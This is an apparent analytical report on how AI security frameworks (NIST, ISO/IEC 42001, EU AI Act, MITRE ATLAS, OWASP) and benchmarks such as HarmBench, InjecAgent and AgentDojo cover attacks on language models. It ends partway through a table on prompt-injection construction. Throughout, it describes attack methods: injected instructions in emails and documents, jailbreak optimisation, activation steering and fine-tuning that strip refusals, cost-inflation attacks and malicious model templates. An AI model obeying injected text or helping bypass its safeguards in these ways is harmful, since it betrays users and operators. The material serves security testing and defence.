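NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that connect the AI Risk Management Framework to other documents. NIST made a few of them, and outside organisations submitted the rest. To qualify, a crosswalk must map to a resource that is free online, represent NIST's framework accurately and not advertise a product. The conditions do not require an accurate account of the other document. NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not endorse the other resource or imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

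Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. It uses the final draft of the standard, not the published text, and has no relationship types or strength scores. The most relevant row for security testing is Measure 2.7, which covers evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. Microsoft matches it to seven ISO entries. The right-hand column gives constructed examples of records an organisation might offer for each.

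| ISO/IEC 42001 entry | Possible record |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment with other organisational policies (B.2.3) | A note relating the AI policy to the security policy |
| AI roles and responsibilities (B.3.2) | A chart naming the person in charge of AI security |
| AI system impact assessment process (B.5.2) | The procedure for assessing impacts |
| Objectives for responsible development (B.6.1.2) | A list of goals that includes security |
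| Documentation of design and development (B.6.2.3) | A diagram of the system |
| Data for development and enhancement (B.7.2) | Rules for managing training data |
| Objectives for responsible use (B.9.3) | A statement of acceptable uses |

An organisation could produce all seven records without once attacking its system. ISO/IEC 42001 does have an entry on verification and validation (B.6.2.4), which Microsoft matches to NIST's entries on reliability (Measure 2.5) and safety (Measure 2.6). Its absence from the security row is therefore the mapper's choice or oversight, not a gap in the standard. Someone who uses the crosswalk to look up security evaluation will miss the entry, although an organisation that implements the whole standard will still find it.

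The mail assistant example shows how much detail is lost between ATLAS and the ISO entries. ATLAS describes an instruction that arrives in content the model reads, which a tester can imitate. Measure 2.7 doesn't mention the email, the instruction or the attacker, but it still includes the duty to evaluate security. The seven ISO entries omit that duty too. A company could plant a harmless instruction, watch what the assistant did, and file the results under the impact assessment process. The crosswalk would not distinguish it from a company that filed a blank assessment form under the same heading.

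Reading the table backwards makes the problem worse, because the impact assessment process appears in at least 11 rows, including those on business value, potential benefits and privacy. An analyst who starts from memory poisoning, follows OWASP's match to that process, and then follows Microsoft's matches back to NIST ends up with a list that covers much of responsible AI management but contains nothing specific to an agent's memory.

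The table also has clerical errors. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and it lists Govern 5.2 twice with different matches. These errors are easy to spot, but they suggest that nobody checked the table closely against the standard.

NIST's own crosswalk to European law is older still, dating from January 2023. It relates the proposed AI Act, which the EU did not adopt until June 2024, to broad characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as security and fairness. It is useful for comparing aims, but a company can't use it to find its obligations in the final law.

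Dhiman's August 2026 comparison covers the final Act, including the amendments agreed in May. It groups the shared content of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the Act into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. One domain covers security, robustness and accuracy. It connects Article 15 of the Act to three of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI and to ISO's controls on security and the system's life cycle. Prompt injection, model extraction and denial of service would all fall into this domain. Dhiman chose broad domains so that they would still apply if the law changed, but they are too broad to distinguish one attack from another.

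OWASP's April version included a checklist for complying with the EU AI Act by August 2026. In May, the EU agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The checklist's matches to articles may still be sound, but its deadline for those duties is out of date.

Dhiman also warns that a standard doesn't gain legal status by matching the Act. Following a harmonised standard under Article 40 will create a presumption that a system complies with the Act. Until such standards exist, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that a particular high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof a category error that can create liability.

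### Reusing evidence

People who make these mappings can reply that they meant them for reusing audit evidence, not for choosing tests. NIST (2023) presents its crosswalks in this spirit, as support for a voluntary framework whose roadmap makes alignment with international standards a top priority. On this view, an ISO entry serves to organize evidence, so it isn't a flaw that the entry doesn't describe prompt injection.

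Dhiman illustrates reuse with a hospital system that sorts medical images so that radiologists see urgent cases first. Its makers would combine their clinical validation, robustness tests and cybersecurity work into one set of evidence and map it to Article 15, to NIST's characteristics of safety and security, and to the relevant ISO controls. They would then not need three separate collections of similar documents. Dhiman leaves measuring the saved effort to future work, but some saving seems likely.

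Reuse has limits even for auditors, because an ISO control applies to the organisation, while many duties under the Act apply to a single system. Dhiman therefore recommends keeping both an organisational control and a system-specific record. In the hospital example, the evidence would need to include results for the image-sorting system as well as a general policy on security testing.

The reply works well for the tables on NIST's site, but less well for OWASP's crosswalk, because OWASP also recommends the crosswalk for assessing coverage gaps. The April version offered a coverage score in 60 seconds, and a security manager who sees few gaps there may reasonably conclude that little testing remains. To OWASP's credit, the same repository directs people writing a test plan to the files on the AI Testing Guide and ATLAS, not the ISO ones.

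Insurers face the same choice between records and tests. Trout and colleagues recommend reusing a customer's existing audit report to speed up underwriting, but they also tell insurers to conduct or require performance evaluations and red teaming. AIUC, which led the report, has a commercial interest in audits that insurers accept, yet the report doesn't treat those audits as sufficient.

Publishers could prevent much of the confusion by labelling loose matches as loose. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, does this in a mapping from its cloud security controls to a set of rules for detecting attacks on agents. It calls the mapping "one-way and lossy" and explains that the rules detect things close to a control's purpose but are not equivalent to the control.

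## Do OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST describe the same attacks?

OWASP's list for LLM applications, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy all describe attacks or the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so they should be easier to align with each other than an attack list is with a management standard. They overlap on the best-known attacks, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. They differ on less familiar attacks and on how much of an attack they record.

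### Sorting ATLAS cases into OWASP categories

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared two of the three. They took 52 case studies from ATLAS and coded them against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Their method, directed content analysis, starts from categories fixed in advance and assigns each text to them. They found substantial but uneven alignment, with three kinds of gap:

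- OWASP categories that are rare among the ATLAS cases
- vulnerabilities tied to one modality (a type of input or output, such as images or speech)
- preparation by attackers that OWASP doesn't record

The published abstract gives no counts and doesn't name the rare categories. Judging by the two frameworks, likely candidates include misinformation, because it doesn't require an attacker, and running up a victim's costs, which is part of OWASP's unbounded consumption. ATLAS has an entry for the latter, Cost Harvesting, but MITRE (2026) labels it "Feasible", meaning it has worked in research. An OWASP category can therefore be rare among ATLAS's cases even though ATLAS has a technique for it, so the first gap doesn't show that ATLAS omits anything.

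Face recognition is a plausible example of the second gap. MITRE reports that an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. ATLAS has a technique for fooling such a system (Evade AI Model), but OWASP's list is for applications built on language models and has no equivalent.

The degree of alignment also depends on the date of the sample. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 57 in May 2026, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a project that added more than 20 case studies and expanded ATLAS's coverage of language models and agents, which probably accounts for some of the growth. Attacks on language models fit a list of language-model risks more easily than attacks on image classifiers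 do, so the same study would probably have found less alignment a year earlier. The case studies also cover only attacks that someone chose to report or demonstrate, so a category that is rare in ATLAS may be common in practice.

### Why the lists differ

A 2020 exercise described by CyberDefenders shows how the three designs lead to different entries. Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

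ATLAS has a technique for each step. Train Proxy via Replication covers building the copy, Black-Box Transfer covers finding inputs on the copy that also work on the original, and Evade AI Model covers using them. This level of detail suits people who want to repeat an attack or work out where they could have stopped it.

NIST's taxonomy has fewer steps and groups them by the attacker's aim. It classifies copying the model as model extraction, which breaches privacy, and fooling the model as black-box evasion, which violates its integrity. A researcher can use these entries to find other attacks with the same aim, but the entries don't record that the copying made the evasion possible.

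OWASP's list doesn't apply to Microsoft's model, which was not a language model. If it had been, the "unbounded consumption" entry would have covered the copying, but no entry would have covered the search for bad inputs. That omission is reasonable because the search takes place on the attacker's own computer, where the application's builder can't see or prevent it. A list for builders needs to include measures they can take, such as limiting queries and reducing the detail in the model's answers.

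Much of the preparation in ATLAS is also outside a builder's control, such as reading a company's research papers and technical blogs to learn which models it uses. But some preparation leaves traces that a builder could check. Large datasets often consist of links to files on the web, and ATLAS describes attackers buying expired domains that such a dataset still links to and replacing the files with poisoned ones. OWASP lists the resulting data poisoning, but a team that worked only from the OWASP entry might inspect its data for poisoned examples without checking whether any of the linked domains had changed owners.

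### The 2025 correspondence tables

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) made a more detailed comparison for the Japan AI Safety Institute in *Securing AI Systems*. They argue that NIST's list is repetitive because it classifies attacks by aim. They say its entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe the same attacks with different objectives, and model poisoning has three separate identifiers. Their own guide sorts attacks by technical method into eleven types. One type, gathering information about training data, has six forms, so there are 16 attacks to match.

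The guide's tables match 14 of the 16 to NIST's 2025 taxonomy and 11 to ATLAS as it stood in mid-2025. Few of the matches are one-to-one. Prompt injection, in which the guide includes jailbreaks, corresponds to six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques. Conversely, a single NIST entry, Reconstruction, corresponds to three of the guide's attacks:

- Attribute inference works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data.
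- Model inversion builds a typical example of a category, such as a face that the model strongly associates with a name.
- Data reconstruction recovers particular training records.

The two attacks without a NIST match are adversarial fine-tuning and code injection. In code injection, an attacker hides a program in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. ATLAS includes this attack, and MITRE labels it as a technique that attackers have used in real incidents.

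NIST's lead over ATLAS depends largely on two loose matches. The guide pairs prompt stealing, which recovers the prompt behind a generated image, with NIST's Data Extraction, but it also uses that entry for a different attack, retrieving memorised training data. The second match pairs Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, with Model Extraction, although stealing a model is only one of Rowhammer's uses. Without these matches, NIST would cover 12 of the 16 attacks, one more than ATLAS.

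Like other one-way tables, these can't show attacks that are missing from the guide. For example, none of the guide's 16 attacks covers Publish Hallucinated Entities, which has been in ATLAS since March 2025. Language models sometimes invent names of software packages, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for people to install the malicious package.

The guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues recommends file formats such as GGUF as protection against code injection, because these formats hold a model's weights without executable code. GGUF files can also carry the template that arranges text before the model reads it, and in July 2026 MITRE added a technique in which the attacker changes this template. A malicious template can insert hidden instructions into later conversations without changing the weights, so checking only the weights would not reveal the attack.

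### Five attacks that the guide did not find in ATLAS

The table compares the five attacks with related entries in ATLAS's July 2026 release.

| Attack | Guide's match in NIST | Related ATLAS entry | Does the ATLAS entry describe the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute inference | Reconstruction | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Partly |
| Property inference | Property Inference | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Yes, but not by name |
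| Prompt stealing | Data Extraction | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | No |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) and Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Mostly |
| Rowhammer | Model Extraction | Hardware (AML.T0010.000) | No |

It is harder to tell what MITRE has added since the guide appeared in June 2025. All the entries in the table are older than the guide, but MITRE last modified them in May 2026, and the release doesn't show which words changed. The jailbreak entry cites research from 2026, so at least part of it is new, but the passage on fine-tuning could be older.

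In **attribute inference**, the attacker already knows part of a person's record, such as an age and gender taken from social media, and infers a sensitive value, such as a genetic variant, from how the model responds to inputs. ATLAS's entry on model inversion mentions something similar, reconstructing sensitive features from a model's confidence scores. But it doesn't mention starting from a partial record of a known person, so a tester who followed it might not try that.

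**Property inference** reveals a fact about the whole training dataset, such as the proportion of people from a particular group. The attacker trains several models on data that has the property and several on data that lacks it, then trains another model to distinguish the two sets of models by their internal parameters or outputs, and applies it to the target. ATLAS's entry on membership inference covers this in a phrase about "global characteristics" of the training data, which a reader searching for "property inference" could easily miss. Membership inference and property inference also need different tests, since a hospital's model might not reveal whether any one patient was in the data but still reveal what share of the patients had a disease.

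**Prompt stealing** recovers an image generator's prompt from a finished picture. People sell carefully written prompts of this kind. In the method that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, one model captions the picture's subject and another identifies keywords for its style, which together closely approximate the original prompt. ATLAS's entry on system prompts covers a different target, the developer's instructions to a language model, which an attacker obtains by prompting the model to reveal them or by finding them in a configuration file. A defence against those methods would not protect an image that is already public.

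In **adversarial fine-tuning**, an attacker trains a model further on a relatively small set of examples, which can reverse its safety training or make it reveal private data that it learned earlier. ATLAS's jailbreak entry now includes fine-tuning a model to reduce its refusals, when the model is open or the attacker has full access to its weights. The entry on poisoning a model also lists fine-tuning as a method. Neither entry describes the privacy attack, which requires only access to a fine-tuning function and a limited set of well-chosen examples. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore follow both entries without testing for these leaks.

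A **Rowhammer** attack reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over, which can cause electrical interference that flips bits in neighbouring rows. If those rows hold a model's parameters or the code that runs it, the attacker can corrupt them. The guide cites FrameFlip, which degrades neural networks by corrupting the code they run on, and DeepSteal, which uses bit flips to recover part of a model's weights. ATLAS's hardware entry is about supply-chain tampering, whereas Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips that nobody has tampered with.

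Rowhammer also shows that a match depends on how a framework classifies attacks. NIST classifies them by aim, so DeepSteal, which steals weights through a memory chip, can count as model extraction. It doesn't fit ATLAS's entry for model extraction, which specifies repeated queries to the model as the method. But the NIST match covers only theft, so someone who relied on it would have no reason to test for the damage that FrameFlip causes.

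### Differences of purpose and real omissions

Coverage ratings often treat every absence as a weakness. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, rated several frameworks on seven dimensions, using "Yes", "Partial" and "No". These are the ratings for five of the dimensions:

| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
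| Content safety | No | Partial | No |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Stages of the life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Multi-agent systems and tools | No | Partial | Partial |
| Multiple modalities | No | Partial | No |

ATLAS's "No" for content safety reflects its purpose, since a catalogue of attacks on AI systems doesn't need a list of harmful topics. The "No" for multi-agent systems and tools is hard to defend, at least for tools, because in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report, MITRE added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and for leaking data through its tools. The "No" for multiple modalities is also too harsh, since ATLAS includes attacks on face recognition. Cisco gave its own framework "Yes" on all seven dimensions.

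It is fairer to judge a framework only on attacks within its own scope. By that standard, OWASP's lack of entries for reconnaissance or face recognition is not a fault. Kiribuchi and colleagues similarly write that OWASP's list doesn't aim to classify attackers' tactics and techniques in detail. A company that builds a face recognition system needs a different list. But an instruction hidden in an image that a chatbot reads is within OWASP's scope, because the chatbot is an LLM application.

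The main problem with how ATLAS covers attribute and property inference is a lack of detail. MITRE groups them with related privacy attacks, and separate entries would make them easier to find and test.

Prompt stealing is a borderline case for ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. The attack needs only a system's published output, and the victim is the person who wrote the prompt, so MITRE could reasonably leave it out. But ATLAS's entry on system prompts cites their value as intellectual property, and the same reasoning applies to prompts that people sell.

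The case for adding Rowhammer to ATLAS is stronger. ATLAS already includes general techniques, such as phishing and stealing passwords from a computer's memory, when attackers can use them against AI systems, so Rowhammer need not be left to a general security catalogue just because it is a general hardware attack. DeepSteal is more specific to AI than phishing or password theft, because it targets the model's weights. ATLAS also includes techniques that have only worked in research, so a lack of known incidents would not justify leaving Rowhammer out.

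NIST's missing entries also differ in importance. Omitting code injection is easier to excuse, because the attack exploits how software loads a file and doesn't depend on how a model learns or responds. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can be used to get around restrictions on misuse and to expose private data, which are two of the aims by which NIST classifies attacks. If the guide's table is right, leaving adversarial fine-tuning out of the taxonomy's entries is a real omission. However, NIST's report reviews more than 400 references, so it may discuss the attack without giving it its own entry.

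## Which attack classes in the research literature have no standard test?

Several frameworks can describe the same attack without providing a test for it. Testers usually get ready-made tests from benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks published an audit that compared six benchmarks with the attacks in 932 research papers. They divided the attacks into 24 kinds and concluded that the benchmarks cover at most six. They reported that no benchmark tests for attacks that make a system slow or expensive, or for attacks on a model's internal computations.

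MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, wrote in February that many jailbreak benchmarks include attacks chosen without a stated principle, so outsiders can't check whether the selection represents the attacks that exist.

### Sorting the attacks

The auditors took their papers from a database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI systems. They kept papers about attacks on language models in use and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list every named attack in each paper. This produced 6,366 mentions, which the auditors reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging different names for the same attack.

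The merging mattered because researchers name attacks inconsistently. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the request. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers. In 16 other cases, different methods shared a name. A tester therefore can't tell from titles whether two papers describe the same attack, and can mistake a renamed attack for a new one.

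The auditors then matched the attacks to a branching taxonomy that ends in 507 attack types, or "leaves". The papers supplied attacks for 401 leaves. The auditors added the other 106 from threat models, and no paper in the collection mentioned them.

| Branch | Leaves | Mentions in papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | 316 | 2,869 |
| Methods for generating attacks, such as GCG | 77 | 2,465 |
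| Prompt injection | 47 | 472 |
| Information disclosure | 35 | 101 |
| Service disruption | 26 | 134 |
| Manipulation of how the model generates text | 6 | 82 |

Leaves vary a lot in breadth. Sixty each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and one for subtly altered images contains 126 attacks.

### Four targets and six techniques

To compare the attacks with benchmarks, the auditors placed every leaf in a grid. The four rows describe what the attacker wants:

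- **Safety bypass:** the model produces content that it should refuse to produce.
- **System hijacking:** the model takes an action for the attacker, such as calling a tool.
- **Information exfiltration:** the system reveals private data or its hidden instructions.
- **Service disruption:** the system becomes slow, expensive or less useful.

The auditors classify writing malicious code as safety bypass and running it as system hijacking. They separate the two because filtering a model's output can stop it from writing such code, while stopping it from running the code calls for limits on what the model can access.

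The six columns describe techniques, which the auditors define by the defence that would stop them.

| Technique | How the attack works | Defence that would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructional | Plain instructions override the developer's | A model that always gives the developer's instructions priority |
| Persuasion | Role play, deception or pressure wins the model over | Safety training that resists manipulation |
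| Obfuscation | Encoding, another language or odd characters disguise the request | A model that recognises the request in any form |
| Cross-modal | The attack arrives as an image, sound or video | Equally strong safety measures for every type of input |
| Indirect injection | The attack arrives in a document or tool output | A model that separates outside data from instructions |
| Model internals | The attacker reads or alters the model's computations | Protection built into the model's architecture |

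Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and accepted 184 (92.0%). That figure depends on how strict the experts were. On 115 cases they judged separately, one accepted 92% of Gemini's answers and the other 72%. The two experts chose the same leaf 70.4% of the time (kappa 0.70) and the same grid cell 86.1% of the time (kappa 0.84), so the cells are more reliable than the leaves.

An expert also read 13 papers to see what Gemini had missed. Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks (89.4%) and had not invented any. The nine it missed were all lesser known, so the audit probably undercounts obscure attacks. The expert saw Gemini's list before reading eight of the papers, which could have made omissions in those eight harder to notice.

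None of these figures measures the accuracy of the main finding. The auditors placed each benchmark in the grid by hand after reading its documentation.

### What the main benchmarks test

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether jailbreaks work. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 200 are ordinary requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with a background text and 110 come with an image. An attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, and a classifier checks whether the model's response carries out the behaviour. The score is the percentage of test cases that succeed. The first release compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of responses at 512 tokens (the units of text that models process) because they found that length alone could change success rates by up to 30%.

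*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests indirect prompt injection against agents. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions would cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. The other 32 would steal data, and the attack succeeds only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the malicious text, so InjecAgent doesn't test how the agent plans its work.

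*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the same kind of attack in a working imitation of the user's software. It has four environments, for office work, Slack, travel and banking. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. A program scores each run by checking the state of the environment, for example whether money has left the account. The scorer is not a language model because an injection that fooled the agent might fool that model too. AgentDojo is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

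The auditors' mapping puts these benchmarks in the following cells. "No leaf" marks a cell for which the taxonomy contains no attack.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | None (no leaf) | None |
| System hijacking | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None (no leaf) |
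| Information exfiltration | None | None | None | None (no leaf) | InjecAgent, AgentDojo (no leaf) | None |
| Service disruption | None | None | None | None (no leaf) | None | None |

Benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, two of them only partially. The auditors write that the three benchmarks don't overlap, but their own mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. HarmBench is the only benchmark that covers cells the others don't.

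The auditors also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and found that they add no new cells. This only weakly supports the finding, because all three are jailbreak benchmarks and were likely to fall in HarmBench's part of the grid.

Nine of the 18 uncovered cells are in the service disruption row or the model internals column. Another eight concern hijacking or data leaks through direct input, such as a user talking a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The last is safety bypass through indirect injection.

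### Service disruption

The best-known attack in this row is OverThink. According to *Clawdrain* (2026), it plants computation-heavy decoy problems in content that the model retrieves, and the model works through them before answering the user. The audit cites an increase of up to 46 times in reasoning tokens across nine leading models, while the answers stayed correct. A response that would normally take 500 reasoning tokens could take 23,000, and a benchmark that checks only the answer would miss the increase.

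Other attacks affect speed or accuracy:

- ThinkTrap increased response times 100-fold. Five malicious requests a minute reduced a service to 1% of its normal capacity.
- CatAttack adds irrelevant text to a question. It tripled error rates and pushed 42% of queries over 1.5 times their token budget.

With agents, the cost can also build up over many tool calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that turns a harmless tool server into one that draws the agent into a long exchange. The attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, and the agent still completed its task. The experiment used an emulator and tasks with a single tool, so the increase might differ in a real product.

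AgentDojo covers part of this row, although the auditors conclude that no benchmark does. It measures "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Debenedetti and colleagues write that this can be read as robustness to denial of service. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for a widely used testing tool, describes the measure in the same way. In that version's results, GPT-4o completed 68.8% of tasks without an attack and 49.4% under attack. AgentDojo can therefore detect an injection that stops an agent from doing its job, but it would miss OverThink, because the agent would still finish the task.

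The auditors also cite BenchOverflow, a benchmark that measures how much excessive output plain-text prompts can make models produce. They use it as evidence that such attacks work, but don't include it among the six benchmarks. If BenchOverflow and AgentDojo's utility measure both count as partial coverage, the total rises from six cells to eight, or a third of the grid.

More recent experiments do record resource use. *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026) tests a defence against three attacks: inflating the agent's context, returning oversized tool outputs, and using errors to trap the agent in a loop. It measures token use and task success as the attacks become more intense. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence reduced token use by only 14% under the heaviest context attack, from about 221,000 to 189,000, but it worked better against oversized tool outputs. *Persistent Billable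 State* (September 2026) studies attacks that run up the bill of agents that call tools. These experiments address the right problem, but each covers particular attacks and defences, and they don't yet provide a common set of cases like HarmBench's for comparing systems.

OverThink also shows a weakness of giving each attack a single cell. The auditors file it under instructional techniques, although its decoy problems arrive in retrieved content, which fits their definition of indirect injection. *SoK* (Hong, Wu et al., 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, avoids this problem by giving each attack every label that applies. OverThink's position doesn't change the audit's total, since the benchmarks the auditors examined cover neither cell, but it would matter to someone using the grid to build a test for either cell.

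### Model internals

Activation steering changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it generates a response. One such attack reduced the refusal rate of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 82% to 2%. Another attack separates the part of the model that detects harm from the part that produces refusals, and disables both. It succeeded on 95% of HarmBench's behaviours.

That result means HarmBench's questions and scoring already work for these attacks, and only the attack methods are missing from its standard set. The auditors argue that this column needs infrastructure that prompt-based benchmarks lack, since the tester must have access to the model's internals. But HarmBench already includes GCG, which requires that kind of access because it uses the model's gradients (calculations of how each change to the input would affect the output). Adding activation steering for open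 models therefore looks feasible.

The auditors also compare GCG's 69% success rate on AdvBench with 96% for an attack that suppresses the words a model uses to refuse. Both attacks were tested on the same behaviours, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Hong and colleagues found that measured success also depends on the model, the attack's settings and the automated judge.

Some attacks in this column, such as membership inference, don't require access to the model's internals. The auditors also include attacks on routers, which send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Attackers redirected 79% to 91% of queries on a commercial router to the expensive model by adding a short string to each query. On another service, costs rose by up to eight times. The attacker's aim is closer to service disruption than to anything else in the grid. A tester can check for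 the attack by recording which model answered.

### Safety bypass through indirect injection

This cell covers attacks in which text in a retrieved document makes the model write something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. InjecAgent and AgentDojo mostly test whether injected text can make an agent take an action, and HarmBench sends its harmful requests directly to the model.

The taxonomy also has no leaf for jailbreaks that arrive in a document. The auditors explain that such an attack must make the model both take instructions from the document and ignore its safety training. Published examples usually hide a persuasive or disguised jailbreak inside the injected text, so the auditors' one-technique rule puts them under other leaves. The gap in the taxonomy is therefore partly a result of how attacks are classified, but there is still no standard test for this one. A company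 could test a model against both jailbreaks and injected commands without trying a jailbreak delivered in a document.

AgentDojo could probably support such tests. One attacker goal in Inspect Evals' version is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, so the benchmark can already score what an agent writes.

### Is coverage 25% or 80%?

Six of 24 cells is 25%. The auditors also counted the share of leaves that fall in covered cells, which came to about 80%. Their published counts are enough to reconstruct the sum approximately:

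| Step | Leaves |
| --- | --- |
| Safety bypass row (74% of 507) | About 375 |
| Subtract the row's model internals leaves | Up to 26 |
| Add hijacking by indirect injection, if all prompt injection leaves belong there | 47 |
| Total in covered cells | About 396 to 422 (78% to 83%) |

The model internals column has 33 leaves. Seven are in the service disruption row and none are in the hijacking row, so at most 26 can be in the safety bypass row.

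The auditors prefer counting cells to counting leaves because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied a subject, not how dangerous it is. Jailbreaking has hundreds of leaves because it has hundreds of papers. Another jailbreak test doesn't help a company that faces attacks on its budget, even if most leaves are jailbreaks.

This is a good reason to reject the 80% figure as a measure of safety. But counting cells is also biased, because it gives every cell equal weight. Hijacking an agent by altering its internal computations requires deep access to a running system, yet it counts as much as hijacking by indirect injection. The percentage also depends on how finely the grid is divided. If the grid had only its four rows, the benchmarks would cover three of them (75%), missing only service disruption. If it had only its six columns, they would cover five (83%), missing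 only model internals. These two gaps are therefore a more dependable finding than the 25%.

The taxonomy has no leaf in the cell for information exfiltration by indirect injection, although InjecAgent alone has 544 data-stealing cases there. The auditors attribute this to a gap in their collection of papers. Another likely reason is that they sorted the benchmark cases by the attacker's goal but put the leaves for similar attacks under hijacking because the agent takes an action. If they had put the data-stealing cases under hijacking too, the benchmarks would cover five cells, or 21%.

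Both methods overstate coverage. HarmBench's four cells contain at least about 350 leaves, but it launched with 18 attack methods, so most leaves in those cells count as covered although HarmBench has no test for them. The tests in a covered cell can also be weak. The US and British governments' AI security institutes have developed stronger attacks for AgentDojo, but these are not public, according to Inspect Evals.

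### The limits of the audit

The grid excludes attacks that happen during training. Gemini's instructions were to skip data poisoning, backdoors and fine-tuning attacks, so neither percentage covers tests for them.

Relying on one database seems to have had little effect on which techniques the taxonomy includes. A human must approve each entry in Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, and Promptfoo doesn't claim that it includes all recent research. To check for omissions, the auditors looked at the papers cited in an independent survey. Of the 26 that met the database's scope, only 8 were in their collection. But the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them. The missing papers could distort the figures on how much research each attack receives, such as the auditors' finding that safety bypass accounts for 84% of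 mentions.

There are also commercial interests to consider. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) advertises an automated testing service with its own private library of attacks, and a finding that public benchmarks have large gaps could help sell it. The database's owner also sells testing software, and OpenAI (2026) agreed to buy the company in March. However, the auditors released their data and code, and anyone can compare their mapping with the benchmarks' documentation. Readers can see the mistake about overlap, for example, in the auditors' own table.

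### Using the benchmarks

The audit examined only benchmarks, and the guides do name some of the attacks the benchmarks omit. OWASP lists unbounded consumption, ATLAS has Cost Harvesting, and NIST's taxonomy includes attacks on availability. A tester who plans with the OWASP list but runs only these public benchmarks will get detailed results for prompt injection and almost nothing for unbounded consumption, a difference that a good overall score could hide.

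Commercial tools may help. Giskard's *Denial Of Service* describes a probe that tries to make an agent produce very long responses or use excessive computing resources. Testers can also add measurements to tests they already run. The auditors recommend recording tokens, response time and cost as well as whether the answer is correct, and stating in advance how many requests the attacker can send and how much load the system should handle.

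For the mail assistant, a tester could measure the computing cost of an ordinary summary, then plant a harmless but laborious puzzle in one of the emails and measure again. The tester might decide beforehand that the assistant fails if the cost more than triples, even if the summary is perfect.

The priority of testing a model's internals depends on who can access the model. Activation steering matters most to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can try it. A hospital that offers its model only through a website can give steering a low priority, but it still needs to test for membership inference if it trained the model on patients' records.

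## Which ways of building a prompt injection do standards and benchmarks miss?

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the OWASP list for LLM applications, but that one entry covers very different attacks. An email meant to make an assistant forward private messages could order it to do so, imitate a notice from the assistant's own software, or claim that the boss needs the messages within the hour. A defence that stops the plain order may not stop the fake notice, so a tester who has tried one wording has tested only part of the entry.

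*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model, or how the attacker found the text (for example, with an optimiser). Under this classification, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's entry have no category for text that imitates a trusted source, and the agent benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes.

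### Six ways to build the same attack

Damianakis and Psounis began by fixing the attacker's request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, rather than by grouping known attacks. They then asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They describe the model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, and each class of attack interferes with one of them. The examples in the table are constructed.

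| Class (name in PIAtlas) | Decision it exploits | Example in an email to a mail assistant | Defence aimed at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
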